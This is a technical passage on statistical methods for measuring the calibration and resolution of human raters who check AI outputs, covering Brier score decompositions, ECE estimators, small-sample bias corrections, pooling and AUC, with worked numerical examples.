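The uncertainty term now depends on the rater's own accuracy. Suppose Rater A took a training course, became right 90% of the time, and started to state 90% on every verdict. A's Brier score would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, entirely because of the gain in accuracy. Calibration error and resolution would both still be zero, and A would be no better at telling which verdicts were wrong. Having everyone judge the same items doesn't solve this, because two raters with different accuracy will still have different uncertainty terms. The comparison between Raters A and B is clean only because both are right 70% of the time.

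Resolution also can't exceed the uncertainty term, because the variance inside the groups can't be negative. A rater who is right 70% of the time can have a resolution of at most 0.21, and one who is right 95% of the time at most 0.0475. A very accurate rater will have low resolution even if their confidence perfectly separates their mistakes from their correct answers, so some researchers, including McAnally and colleagues in the study of changing radar symbols, report resolution as a fraction of the uncertainty term. Rater B's fraction is 0.04 / 0.21, or 19%.

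The same arithmetic gives the earlier formula that links resolution on outputs to resolution on verdicts in balanced cases. For a rater who is 70% accurate, the uncertainty term is 0.25 on outputs and 0.21 on verdicts, and the difference of 0.04 appears as extra resolution on outputs. An overseer who scores verdicts should report accuracy alongside calibration error and resolution, and should not compare the total scores of raters whose accuracy differs. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) similarly warns that, for AI models, the uncertainty term is comparable only within one model and one dataset.

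### The terms as differences between scores

Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) gives a shorter derivation that also makes the terms easier to interpret. It scores three sets of numbers against the same outcomes. The first is the rater's stated confidence. The second is the recalibrated confidence, which replaces each stated level with the share of verdicts at that level that were right. The third is a constant, the rater's overall accuracy.

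| Numbers scored | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Constant 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the stated score minus the recalibrated score, which for Rater B is 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05. This is how much B adds to the score by attaching the wrong numbers to the groups. Resolution is the constant's score minus the recalibrated score, 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, which is what an overseer gains from B's sorting once the numbers are right. Uncertainty is the constant's score, 0.21. Rater A's three scores are identical because A's confidence already is the constant, so A's calibration error and resolution are both zero.

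Siegert points out that the recalibration method and the constant are both choices. Dimitriadis and colleagues, for example, recalibrate with a curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) extends that approach to forecasts of quantities such as temperature. Siegert argues that the constant is often too easy to beat, and that a forecast should be compared with whatever the user would use without it. In his example, forecasts of European summer temperatures had a resolution of 0.079 when he compared them with the long-run record, but only 0.043 when he compared them with a simple forecast based on the previous summer.

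This matters for raters who judge more than one subject. Suppose all of Rater B's verdicts at 100% were about arithmetic and all those at 80% were about law. An overseer who already knew that B gets 90% of arithmetic items and 50% of legal items right could score 0.17 without asking B for any confidence. Against that fallback, B's resolution is 0.17 − 0.17 = 0. B's confidence would only indicate the subject of each item, and it would not help the overseer find the wrong verdicts within law.

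### Other proper scores

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score for a finite set of outcomes, not only the Brier score, splits into uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error. He credits Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg with a similar result from 1982 for two outcomes. Each score has its own measure of the distance between two probabilities, which for the Brier score is the squared difference. Calibration error is the average distance from the stated probability to the observed share, and resolution is the average distance from the base rate to the observed share.

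The calibration error can depend heavily on the choice of score. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to what happened. Under this score (with natural logarithms), the uncertainty term for both raters is 0.61 and Rater B's resolution is 0.10. But B's calibration error is infinite, because B stated 100% confidence in ten verdicts that were wrong. If B had stated 99% instead, the calibration error would be 0.18. An overseer who uses the logarithmic score has to decide in advance how to handle raters who claim certainty.

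Bröcker also shows that if someone can produce one set of forecasts from another without seeing the outcomes, the original set has at least as much resolution under any of these scores. An overseer could replace all of Rater B's confidence ratings with 70% and get a record that scores exactly like Rater A's, but there is no way to get B's record from A's. In this sense B's ratings are strictly more informative than A's, although B has the worse Brier score.

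### When unequal ratings share a group

The derivation assumed that every verdict in a group had the same stated confidence. Raters who can type any number will produce 83%, 85% and 88%, and an overseer will usually pool these into bins such as 80 to 90%, using the average confidence in each bin for cₖ. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), worked out what is missing:

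Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

The within-bin variance measures how much stated confidence varies inside the bins. The within-bin covariance, defined here with a factor of two, is positive if right verdicts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones in the same bin.

For example, suppose an overseer puts all 200 of Rater B's verdicts in one bin from 80 to 100%. The average confidence is 90% and the share right is 70%, so the calibration error is 0.04. With a single bin, resolution is zero. The three terms add up to 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25, but the Brier score is 0.22. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.01 and subtracting the covariance term of 0.04 closes the gap.

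Researchers disagree about where these extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, because an overseer can't easily remove them by relabelling the confidence levels. Score differences of Siegert's kind put them in the calibration error instead. The same 200 verdicts can therefore produce quite different figures:

| Treatment of Rater B's verdicts | Calibration error | Resolution | Total with uncertainty |
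|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate confidence levels | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| One bin, extra terms left out | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One bin, extra terms in resolution | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One bin, extra terms in calibration error | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 |

On real data, the three usual terms can fail to add up to the Brier score even with several bins, if the bins are coarse. Stephenson and colleagues tested the formula on 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than usual at a given place and date. The Brier score was 0.19, and with very few bins the sum of the three terms was up to 25% too high. The extra terms were still substantial with five bins. With ten bins the mismatch is often small. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a mismatch of 0.003 to 0.006 for confidence that AI models stated in words. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks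 Like?* (2026) accepts a mismatch of this kind and uses the three terms only to interpret differences between models.

Both extra terms are zero if each bin contains only one confidence value. An overseer can ensure this by having raters choose from a fixed list, such as 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%, and giving each value its own bin. The three remaining terms then give the Brier score exactly, but the calibration and resolution terms can still be poor estimates of the rater's long-run calibration and resolution if there are few verdicts at each level.

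## Estimating calibration error from bins and limited ratings

An overseer usually wants to know how well calibrated a rater is in general, including on unchecked verdicts. But a rater often has only 40 to 200 checked verdicts, and with so few, the usual estimates are biased in predictable directions.

### Computing the expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers mostly measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of confidence. An overseer computes it in four steps:

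1. Choose the bins, for example 50 to 60%, 60 to 70% and so on.
2. Put each checked verdict in a bin according to its confidence.
3. In each bin, find the average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two, multiply it by the share of all verdicts that fall in the bin, and add up the results.

In the symbols used for the Brier score, with cₖ now the average confidence in bin k:

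ECE = Σ wₖ|cₖ − aₖ|

Rater B's ECE is 0.5 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.20, so B's confidence differs from B's accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. Rater A's ECE is zero.

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the name "expected calibration error" (ECE) in 2015. In 2017 Guo and colleagues used the measure in a widely cited study, which found that deep neural networks were systematically overconfident. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, say the most popular version uses 15 bins of equal width. They also point out that the measure is not a mathematical expectation, and prefer to read the E as "estimated".

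Researchers use the name "ECE" for different quantities. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, reserve it for the average absolute gap. Roelofs and colleagues take the square root of the average squared gap, while Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, use the average squared gap without the square root. Rater B would score 0.20, 0.22 and 0.05 on these three versions. The third version is the calibration error from the Brier score. An overseer who compares a rater's ECE with a published one should check which version the published figure uses.

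### Wide bins hide error

Suppose a rater gives 72% confidence on half of the verdicts and 78% on the other half. The rater is right on 82% of the verdicts given at 72% confidence, but on only 68% of those given at 78%. Confidence is ten points off at both levels, so the true ECE is 0.10. If the overseer puts all the verdicts in one bin from 70 to 80%, the average confidence and the share right are both 75%, so the estimated ECE is zero.

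The errors cancel because one is underconfidence and the other overconfidence. Putting all of Rater B's verdicts in one bin leaves the ECE at 0.20, since B is overconfident at both levels. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also show that, for any choice of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In a test on a real image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

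Finer bins have a different problem. If a rater types a different number every time, each number has only one verdict, and a single right or wrong verdict is almost no evidence of how often the rater is right at that confidence. In Chatterjee and Barber's formal version of this problem, confidence can take any value in a range, and no method can guarantee an accurate estimate without assuming something about how accuracy changes between neighbouring values. A fixed list of confidence values avoids this problem too, because many verdicts share each value.

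### Small bins create error

If a perfectly calibrated rater uses 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% equally often, 40 checked verdicts give eight at each level. The expected number correct at 80% is 6.4, but the actual number must be whole. Six right is 75% and seven is 87.5%, so even the closest result shows a gap of five points. Most results are further off, and because the expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute values, gaps in opposite directions at different levels add up instead of cancelling.

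If a calibrated rater has n verdicts at a level where a share p are right in the long run, the average absolute gap is approximately:

√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The second factor is the standard deviation of the observed share, and the first, about 0.8, converts it into an average absolute distance. With eight verdicts per level, the formula gives gaps of 0.14, 0.14, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.08 for the five levels, so the expected ECE is 0.12. It falls to 0.08 with 100 verdicts in total and to 0.02 with 1,000. Halving the expected ECE takes four times as many verdicts.

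These figures are large enough to reverse a comparison between raters. Suppose a second rater is ten points overconfident at every level and has 1,000 checked verdicts. That rater's ECE will be close to 0.10, which looks better than the perfectly calibrated rater's expected ECE of 0.12 with 40 verdicts.

Roelofs and colleagues simulated AI models with known calibration and measured how often a test would detect miscalibration if it raised a false alarm on 5% of calibrated models. With fewer than 500 samples, the test reliably detected only errors above ten points, and detecting an error of two points took more than 10,000 samples. The simulated confidence scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the required sample sizes will differ somewhat for raters, but a person with 100 checked verdicts is far below either number. This is why Steyvers and colleagues report ECE only for groups of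 people.

### Noise inflates resolution too

At a level with n verdicts and a true share of p, the squared gap between the observed and true shares averages exactly p(1 − p)/n by chance alone. The calibrated rater with 40 verdicts has eight at each of the five levels, and p(1 − p) averages 0.19 across them. The estimated calibration error will therefore average 0.19/8 = 0.024, even though the true error is zero.

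Estimates of resolution are also too high on average, because chance spreads out the observed shares and resolution measures how spread out they are. This rater's true resolution is 0.020. Noise in the five shares adds 0.024, but part of it also moves the overall share, which subtracts 0.19/40 = 0.005. The average estimate is therefore 0.039, nearly twice the true value. For a rater who uses the same five levels but is right 70% of the time at each, confidence carries no information about which verdicts are right, yet the expected estimate of resolution with 40 verdicts is 0.21/8 − 0.21/40 = 0.021.

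| Checked verdicts | ECE of the calibrated rater (truth 0) | Calibration error of the calibrated rater (truth 0) | Resolution of the calibrated rater (truth 0.020) | Resolution of the uninformative rater (truth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.001 |

The Brier score itself has no such bias. With 40 verdicts, the calibrated rater's three terms average 0.024 − 0.039 + 0.205 = 0.190, which is the rater's true expected score, so the bias affects only how the score is divided among the terms. Ferro and Fricker (2012) state in *A bias‐corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the standard formulas overestimate calibration error, underestimate uncertainty, and can bias resolution in either direction. For example, the formulas underestimate resolution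 when confidence perfectly separates right from wrong verdicts, because resolution then equals the uncertainty term and has the same downward bias.

The inflated terms make recalibration look more useful than it is. Subtracting the calibration error from the Brier score should give the score a rater could reach with corrected numbers. For the calibrated rater with 40 verdicts, the result is about 0.166, but no relabelling can improve on 0.190. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns about this optimism.

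The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* scored each person on 100 early judgments in five bins. By the same arithmetic, noise can have added at most about 5 × 0.25/100 = 0.0125 to a calibration error of around 0.063, so most of the error was real. Noise also can't easily explain why only one group improved, because all three groups gave the same number of judgments.

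### Choosing the bins

Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of verdicts. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins had less bias with every binned estimator they tried. The image classifiers they studied were very confident most of the time, so equal-width bins put nearly all predictions at the top and only a few in each lower bin. Raters who rarely report confidence below 80% produce the same pattern.

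But people favor round numbers, which equal-count bins handle badly. If a rater gives exactly 80% confidence on 40% of their verdicts, a bin boundary may fall among those verdicts. The software must then either make the bins unequal in size or split those verdicts arbitrarily between adjacent bins.

Round numbers can also distort the ECE when they fall on the edge of an equal-width bin. Suppose a rater gives 100 verdicts at 75%, of which 85 are right, and 100 at 80%, of which 70 are right. If the bin from 70 to 80% includes its upper edge, both groups land in it, average confidence and accuracy are both 77.5%, and the ECE is zero. If 80% belongs to the next bin up, the ECE is 0.10. In the blood-cell experiment, people often rounded to multiples of 5 or 10%, so the researchers computed every figure under both edge rules and averaged the two. This avoids an arbitrary choice between the rules,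 but it would give 0.05 in the example above. A separate bin for each common value works better, and would give 0.10, the gap between confidence and accuracy at each value.

Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample. Using more bins averages away less of the real calibration error, but it leaves fewer ratings in each bin, so chance adds more apparent error. Chatterjee and Barber give an exact formula for this added error and apply it to someone who is perfectly calibrated and whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With K equal-width bins and N ratings, the expected squared error is about K/(6N) when few bins are empty. For 200 ratings, this is 0.004 with five bins and 0.0125 with 15. The second figure is about the squared calibration error of someone who is 11 points off every time. They also cite a proposal by Futami and Fujisawa to increase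 the number of bins with the cube root of the sample, so eight times as many ratings would justify twice as many bins. For one person with 40 to 200 ratings, three to six bins is about the most the data can support.

An overseer also has to choose between absolute and squared gaps. Absolute gaps are easier to explain, because an ECE of 0.20 means an average gap of 20 percentage points. Squared gaps are part of the Brier score and give more weight to a few confidence levels with very large gaps, which is why Roelofs and colleagues prefer them. Their noise also has a simple formula, so an overseer can subtract it.

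### Subtracting the noise

Ferro and Fricker propose a decomposition with smaller biases, and also show that no fully unbiased one exists. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out their formulas. With nₖ for the number of verdicts in bin k and N for the total, they are:

Corrected calibration error = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

Corrected resolution = Σ wₖ(aₖ − b)² − Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1) + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

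Corrected uncertainty = b(1 − b) + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

The term with nₖ − 1 estimates the noise in each bin from the observed share. A bin with only one verdict gets no correction, because a single verdict gives no idea of the noise. The corrections cancel when the terms are combined, so the Brier score stays the same. For Rater B, and for a version of B with 40 verdicts (18 of 20 right at 100% and 10 of 20 at 80%), they give:

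| | Uncorrected, either sample | Corrected, 200 verdicts | Corrected, 40 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Resolution | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.211 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

B uses only two confidence levels, so the correction is small even with 40 verdicts. It matters more for a rater who spreads 40 verdicts over five levels.

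The correction removes the bias but not the random error. For the perfectly calibrated rater with 40 verdicts, the corrected calibration error averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.017. A rater who is ten points off at every level has a true calibration error of 0.01, so 40 verdicts are too few to distinguish these two raters. With 200 verdicts the standard deviation falls to about 0.003, and an error of ten points will usually be detectable.

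Siegert tested the formulas on artificial forecasts with six probability levels and 250 cases in each trial. The correction reduced the average bias in the calibration error from 0.0032 to −0.0012 and in resolution from 0.0032 to −0.0003. The random error in the calibration estimate was about 0.012, roughly four times the bias that the correction removed. Kumar and colleagues use the same formula for the calibration error. They prove that the number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, but in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. The correction therefore greatly reduces the number of samples needed with 100 bins, but only slightly with five. In their own experiment, the corrected estimate was clearly better with 100 bins, while with ten it mainly avoided very bad estimates.

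The correction is most useful for averages over many raters. If 25 calibrated raters each have 40 verdicts, their uncorrected calibration errors average about 0.024 because each has the same upward bias. The corrected errors average zero, give or take 0.003, but only if the overseer keeps the negative values. A rater's true calibration error can't be negative, but the estimate can be, and it will be for about half of all calibrated raters. Setting those estimates to zero before averaging would raise the average to about 0.007. Siegert gives a variant that shrinks the correction just enough to keep every term within its possible range. It is suitable for describing one rater but has the same drawback in averages.

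Absolute gaps have no such formula. Kumar and colleagues instead simulate new shares around the observed ones, measure how much the ECE rises on average, and subtract that rise. They call the method heuristic, although it did well in their tests on image classifiers. For the calibrated rater with 40 verdicts, it would cut the expected ECE from 0.12 to about 0.07, but much of the bias would remain.

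### Letting the data choose the bins

Some methods avoid fixing the number of bins in advance by assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The sweep method of Roelofs and colleagues starts with two equal-count bins and increases the number until accuracy drops from one bin to the next, then uses the last number before the drop. In their simulations of realistic AI models, the sweep method had the least bias overall, with the greatest advantage in small samples. For perfectly calibrated models, the noise-subtracting estimate had less bias.

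Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same assumption differently. Their method starts with a separate bin for every confidence value and merges neighbouring bins wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. Suppose a rater gives ten verdicts each at 60, 70 and 80% and gets 7, 6 and 9 right. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60% between the first two levels, so the method merges them into one bin with 13 of 20 right, or 65%. The recalibrated values are then 65, 65 and 90%. The calibration error, measured as the Brier score of the stated values minus that of the recalibrated values, is 0.0083, compared with 0.010 for three separate bins.

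Merging removes some of the noise, but the method still fits its curve to the same verdicts it scores, so it tends to report calibration error where there is none. The shared assumption can also fail for people. For the earlier version of Rater B with the two confidence labels swapped, the method would pool both levels and report zero resolution, so an overseer should look at the unmerged shares first.

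### V-ECE and rankECE

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the upward bias by testing a correction on verdicts that weren't used to choose it. The method splits the verdicts into five parts, learns a recalibration curve from four of them, applies the curve to the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. The absolute version uses only whether the curve puts the rater's accuracy above or below the stated confidence. Over the held-out verdicts, it averages confidence minus outcome where the curve indicates overconfidence, and outcome minus confidence where it indicates underconfidence.

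If the curve correctly shows Rater B to be overconfident at both levels, the ten wrong verdicts at 100% contribute 1 each and the 90 right ones contribute 0. At 80%, the 50 wrong verdicts contribute 0.8 each and the 50 right ones −0.2 each. The total is 10 + 40 − 10 = 40, or 0.20 per verdict, which matches B's ECE. For a calibrated rater, any miscalibration the curve shows is noise, which doesn't predict the outcomes of a different set of verdicts, so the estimate averages zero. On average, a poor curve makes the estimate too low, never too high.

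Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on AI predictions with known calibration errors. Most estimators that fit and score the same data overestimated the absolute gap in 69 to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13 to 34%. V-ECE found most of the absolute error (a median of 84%), but only 37% of the squared error. The samples ranged from 915 to 10,177 predictions, though. With 40 verdicts, each test part would contain eight, and the learned curve would often point the wrong way. A curve with one or two parameters is the sensible choice at that size, but the method is untested there. Berta and colleagues also replaced negative totals with zero, which an overseer shouldn't do before averaging over raters.

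The rankECE of Chatterjee and Barber estimates calibration error without bins or a curve. It sorts the verdicts by confidence and computes each verdict's error, which is the outcome minus the confidence. It then multiplies the errors of each pair of neighbours, adds up the products and divides by the number of verdicts. Suppose a rater gives two verdicts at 80% confidence but is right only half the time at that level. Each error is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.8, so it averages −0.3. Because the two outcomes are independent, the product of the errors averages 0.09, which is the true squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Squaring a single error would instead give 0.34 on average, most of it noise.

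The method assumes that accuracy is similar at neighbouring confidence values. The estimate's expected value can't exceed the true squared error, and it falls well short only if accuracy rises and falls sharply between close values. The tests included samples as small as 100, but they used AI models that gave nearly continuous probabilities.

Round numbers produce ties, and ordering the tied verdicts at random would give a different answer each time, so Chatterjee and Barber also provide a version that averages over all possible orders of the tied verdicts. For the calibrated rater with 40 verdicts, averaging halves the standard deviation of the random error, from 0.031 to 0.015. With only a few confidence levels, the result is also almost the same as the corrected calibration error. For Rater B, both methods give 0.048 with 200 verdicts, and they give 0.040 and 0.041 with 40. An overseer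 therefore gains little from rankECE when raters choose from a short list, but it is more useful when they can type any number.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | With 40 to 200 ratings from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bins | Absolute or squared gap | Accuracy varies little inside a bin | Strong upward bias |
| Subtracting noise (Ferro and Fricker; Kumar and colleagues) | Squared gap | Independent verdicts, at least two in each bin | Helps, most of all in averages over raters |
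| Simulated correction (Kumar and colleagues) | Absolute gap | Shares in each bin vary roughly normally | Removes part of the bias |
| Sweep (Roelofs and colleagues) | Square root of the mean squared gap | Accuracy never falls as confidence rises | Keeps the number of bins low, but some bias remains |
| Isotonic bins (Dimitriadis and colleagues) | Difference between Brier scores | Accuracy never falls as confidence rises | Good for drawing the curve, still biased upwards |
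| V-ECE (Berta and colleagues) | Absolute or squared gap | A curve learned on some verdicts fits the others | Untested, and likely to miss real error |
| rankECE (Chatterjee and Barber) | Squared gap | Accuracy is similar at neighbouring values | Helps with free-form numbers, still noisy |

If the overseer mainly suspects general overconfidence, the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy is a much simpler check and often more sensitive than any of these estimates, because it uses all the verdicts at once. For a rater who is ten points overconfident at every confidence level, its standard error is about three points with 200 verdicts and seven with 40. It misses errors that cancel between levels, so it can supplement the other estimates but not replace them.

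### Confidence intervals

The overseer can use the bootstrap to see how much an estimate might vary. This means drawing a new set of verdicts at random from the checked ones, allowing repeats, computing the figure again, and doing this perhaps 1,000 times. Taking the middle 95% of the results as the interval gives a badly wrong answer for an uncorrected calibration error, because the original sample already contains noise and resampling adds more. For the calibrated rater with 40 verdicts, the uncorrected figure averages 0.024 and the resampled ones about 0.045. Such an interval will almost never include the true value of zero.

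It is better to centre the interval on the corrected estimate and use the bootstrap only for its width. Kumar and colleagues use the variance of the resampled figures in this way to set an upper bound on the calibration error. Siegert instead gives formulas for the variances. In the tests with 250 forecasts, intervals of two standard deviations on either side contained the true value in 91 to 97 of 100 trials, depending on the term. The formulas are less trustworthy with 40 verdicts because they use an approximation that is accurate only when the observed shares are close to the true ones.

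An overseer can also simulate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated rater would get. The simulation keeps the rater's actual confidence ratings, randomly marks each verdict right or wrong using the stated confidence as the probability that it is right, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. For the rater with five levels and 40 verdicts, about one simulated ECE in 20 would be above roughly 0.2. With 200 verdicts, that threshold falls to about 0.09, so an observed ECE of 0.08 is no evidence of miscalibration.

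All of these methods treat verdicts as independent. If several verdicts concern near-copies of the same AI output, the rater will tend to be right or wrong on all of them together, so the intervals will be too narrow. Resampling whole groups of related verdicts corrects this.

### Pooling raters

Pooling 40 verdicts from each of 25 raters gives 1,000 verdicts and greatly reduces the noise, but the pooled figures describe the group and can be wrong for every rater in it.

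Suppose two raters each give 100 verdicts, all at 80% confidence. The first is right 65% of the time and the second 95%. Together they are right on 160 of 200 verdicts, or 80%, so the pooled calibration error is zero. But the first is overconfident by 15 points and the second is underconfident by 15 points, so each has a calibration error of 0.0225. An overseer who relied on the pooled figure would trust the first rater too much and the second too little.

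Pooling can also create resolution. Suppose one rater says 90% on each of 100 verdicts and is right on 90, while another says 60% on each of 100 verdicts and is right on 60. Both are perfectly calibrated, but both have zero resolution because neither varies their confidence. In the pooled data, 90% of verdicts are right at one confidence level and 60% at the other. Overall, 75% are right, so resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. The counts match those of the single rater described earlier who gave half of the verdicts at 90% and half at 60%. An overseer can use that rater's confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck, but the pair's confidence only shows which rater is less accurate, which an overseer with an answer key already knows.

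Pooling also requires deciding how much each rater should count. If one rater has 1,000 checked verdicts and nine others have 100 each, the first supplies more than half of the data. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) addresses a similar problem with forecasts of world events. Some questions stayed open for months and collected a new forecast every day, so they would have dominated a plain average. The tournament averaged within each question first and then across questions, and Merkle and Hartman showed how to split a score with unequal weights into the usual terms. For raters, the same method would weight each verdict by one divided by that rater's number of verdicts, and replace the count in each bin with the sum of these weights.

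They also warn that the split means little when the scored event changes from one question to the next. For example, a base rate for "the first listed answer" across elections, stock prices and disease counts has no sensible interpretation. If the scored event is instead whether the rater's verdict is right, it is the same for every item. Even so, pooling easy and hard subjects can create resolution, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and law.

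### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, is a compromise between scoring each rater alone and pooling all raters. It fits a separate calibration curve for each rater, on the assumption that the curves resemble one another, and estimates from the data how much they differ. The fewer verdicts a rater has given, the more the model pulls their curve away from their own record and toward the group's average. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

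For example, suppose that raters who say 80% are right 75% of the time on average, and that their individual accuracies have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. One rater got four of eight checked verdicts right at 80% confidence. The variance between raters is 0.1² = 0.01, and the sampling variance of the share correct in eight verdicts is about 0.75 × 0.25/8 = 0.023. The rater's own record therefore gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.023), or 30%, and the estimated accuracy is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 75%, about 68%. If the rater had got 40 of 80 right, the record would get a weight of 81% and the estimate would be 55%.

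The researchers in the blood-cell experiment used such models in two ways. First, they computed binned calibration error and resolution for each person and fitted a multilevel model to the results. This accounts for differences between people but doesn't remove the noise that binning adds. Second, they fitted a multilevel model directly to the individual judgments, describing each person's curve with two parameters, one for how extreme the probabilities are and one for an overall bias toward higher or lower probabilities (the linear-in-log-odds model). This version needs no bins, and 300 people with 220 judgments each provided plenty of data to fit it.

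This approach requires more assumptions. The curve must have roughly the right shape, and the raters must be similar enough that data from the group helps estimate each member's calibration. A new rater who is much worse than the others will look closer to average than they are until enough verdicts accumulate. If the overseer knows of distinct groups, such as specialists and novices, the model should give each group its own average. With only three or four raters, there is too little data to estimate well how much raters differ, so it is safer to report each one separately with a wide interval.

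### What to report

- The scored event, the number of checked verdicts for each rater, and how the overseer chose them
- The number of verdicts, average confidence and share right at each confidence level, so that others can recompute everything
- Accuracy and the Brier score alongside calibration error and resolution
- Whether the calibration figure uses absolute gaps, squared gaps or a square root, and which correction it includes
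- The bins and the rule for ratings that fall on an edge
- The score that a perfectly calibrated rater would get with the same confidence ratings
- An interval for each estimate, with the method behind it and any negative values left in
- Whether each figure describes one rater, an average over raters or pooled verdicts, and how much weight each rater has

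## Measuring whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones

Fleming and Lau distinguish bias, which is how confident a person is overall, from sensitivity, which is how well that confidence separates the person's right answers from the wrong ones. A shy person may know which answers are likely to be wrong but still give every answer the lowest rating, and no formula can recover that knowledge from identical ratings.

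### Resolution as a fraction of its maximum

Dividing resolution by its maximum, the uncertainty term, gives a scale from 0 to 1:

Normalised resolution = resolution / b(1 − b)

This is 0 for Rater A and 0.19 for Rater B. In *Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment*, Yaniv, Yates and Smith (1991) built a measure on Murphy's resolution that can be interpreted as the percentage of variance a judge accounts for. It also corrects the bias that small samples cause.

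Yaniv and colleagues also link their measure to Pearson's chi-square, a standard test of whether two classifications are related. Multiplying normalised resolution by the number of verdicts gives the chi-square statistic, which is 38 for Rater B. With two confidence levels and independent verdicts, chance would produce a value above 3.8 only one time in 20, so the link between B's confidence and B's accuracy is almost certainly not due to chance.

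### AUC

To compute the AUC, an overseer pairs every right verdict with every wrong one. A pair counts 1 if the right verdict has the higher confidence, 0.5 if the two are tied and 0 if the wrong verdict has the higher confidence. The AUC is the average over all pairs. Rater B has 140 × 60 = 8,400 of them:

| Confidence in the right verdict | Confidence in the wrong verdict | Pairs | Value of each | Total |
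|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90 × 50 = 4,500 | 1 | 4,500 |
| 100% | 100% | 90 × 10 = 900 | 0.5 | 450 |
| 80% | 80% | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 0.5 | 1,250 |
| 80% | 100% | 50 × 10 = 500 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 6,200, so Rater B's AUC is 6,200/8,400 = 0.74. All of Rater A's pairs are ties, so A's AUC is 0.5, the same as chance.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of right verdicts an overseer keeps (vertical axis) against the share of wrong verdicts kept (horizontal axis) as the confidence threshold for keeping a verdict changes. Keeping only the verdicts B gave with 100% confidence retains 64% of the right ones and 17% of the wrong ones. The area under the straight lines joining the lower left corner, this point and the upper right corner is 0.74.

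*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) warns that the AUC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones is not the AUC machine-learning researchers usually report, which measures how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones. The earlier rater, who gave outputs an 80% or 20% chance of being correct and was calibrated at both levels, has an AUC of 0.80 for separating correct outputs from incorrect ones, but 0.5 for separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

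The AUC is undefined for a rater whose checked verdicts are all right or all wrong, because there are no pairs of a right and a wrong verdict to compare. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of people who use AI assistants, tested people on only six questions and had to leave out 191 of 427 people in three of its groups for this reason. Among the rest, the average AUC was 0.70 to 0.75, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3 across people. Very accurate raters pose a similar problem even with more verdicts. If a rater gets 38 of 40 right, all 76 pairs depend on the confidence attached to two mistakes.

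### The slope and the covariance

A simpler measure is the difference between a rater's mean confidence on right verdicts and on wrong ones. Rater B's mean confidence is 92.9% when right and 83.3% when wrong, a difference of 9.5 points. Rater A's difference is zero. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) used this measure to see how well people could monitor their memory of which work they had done with AI.

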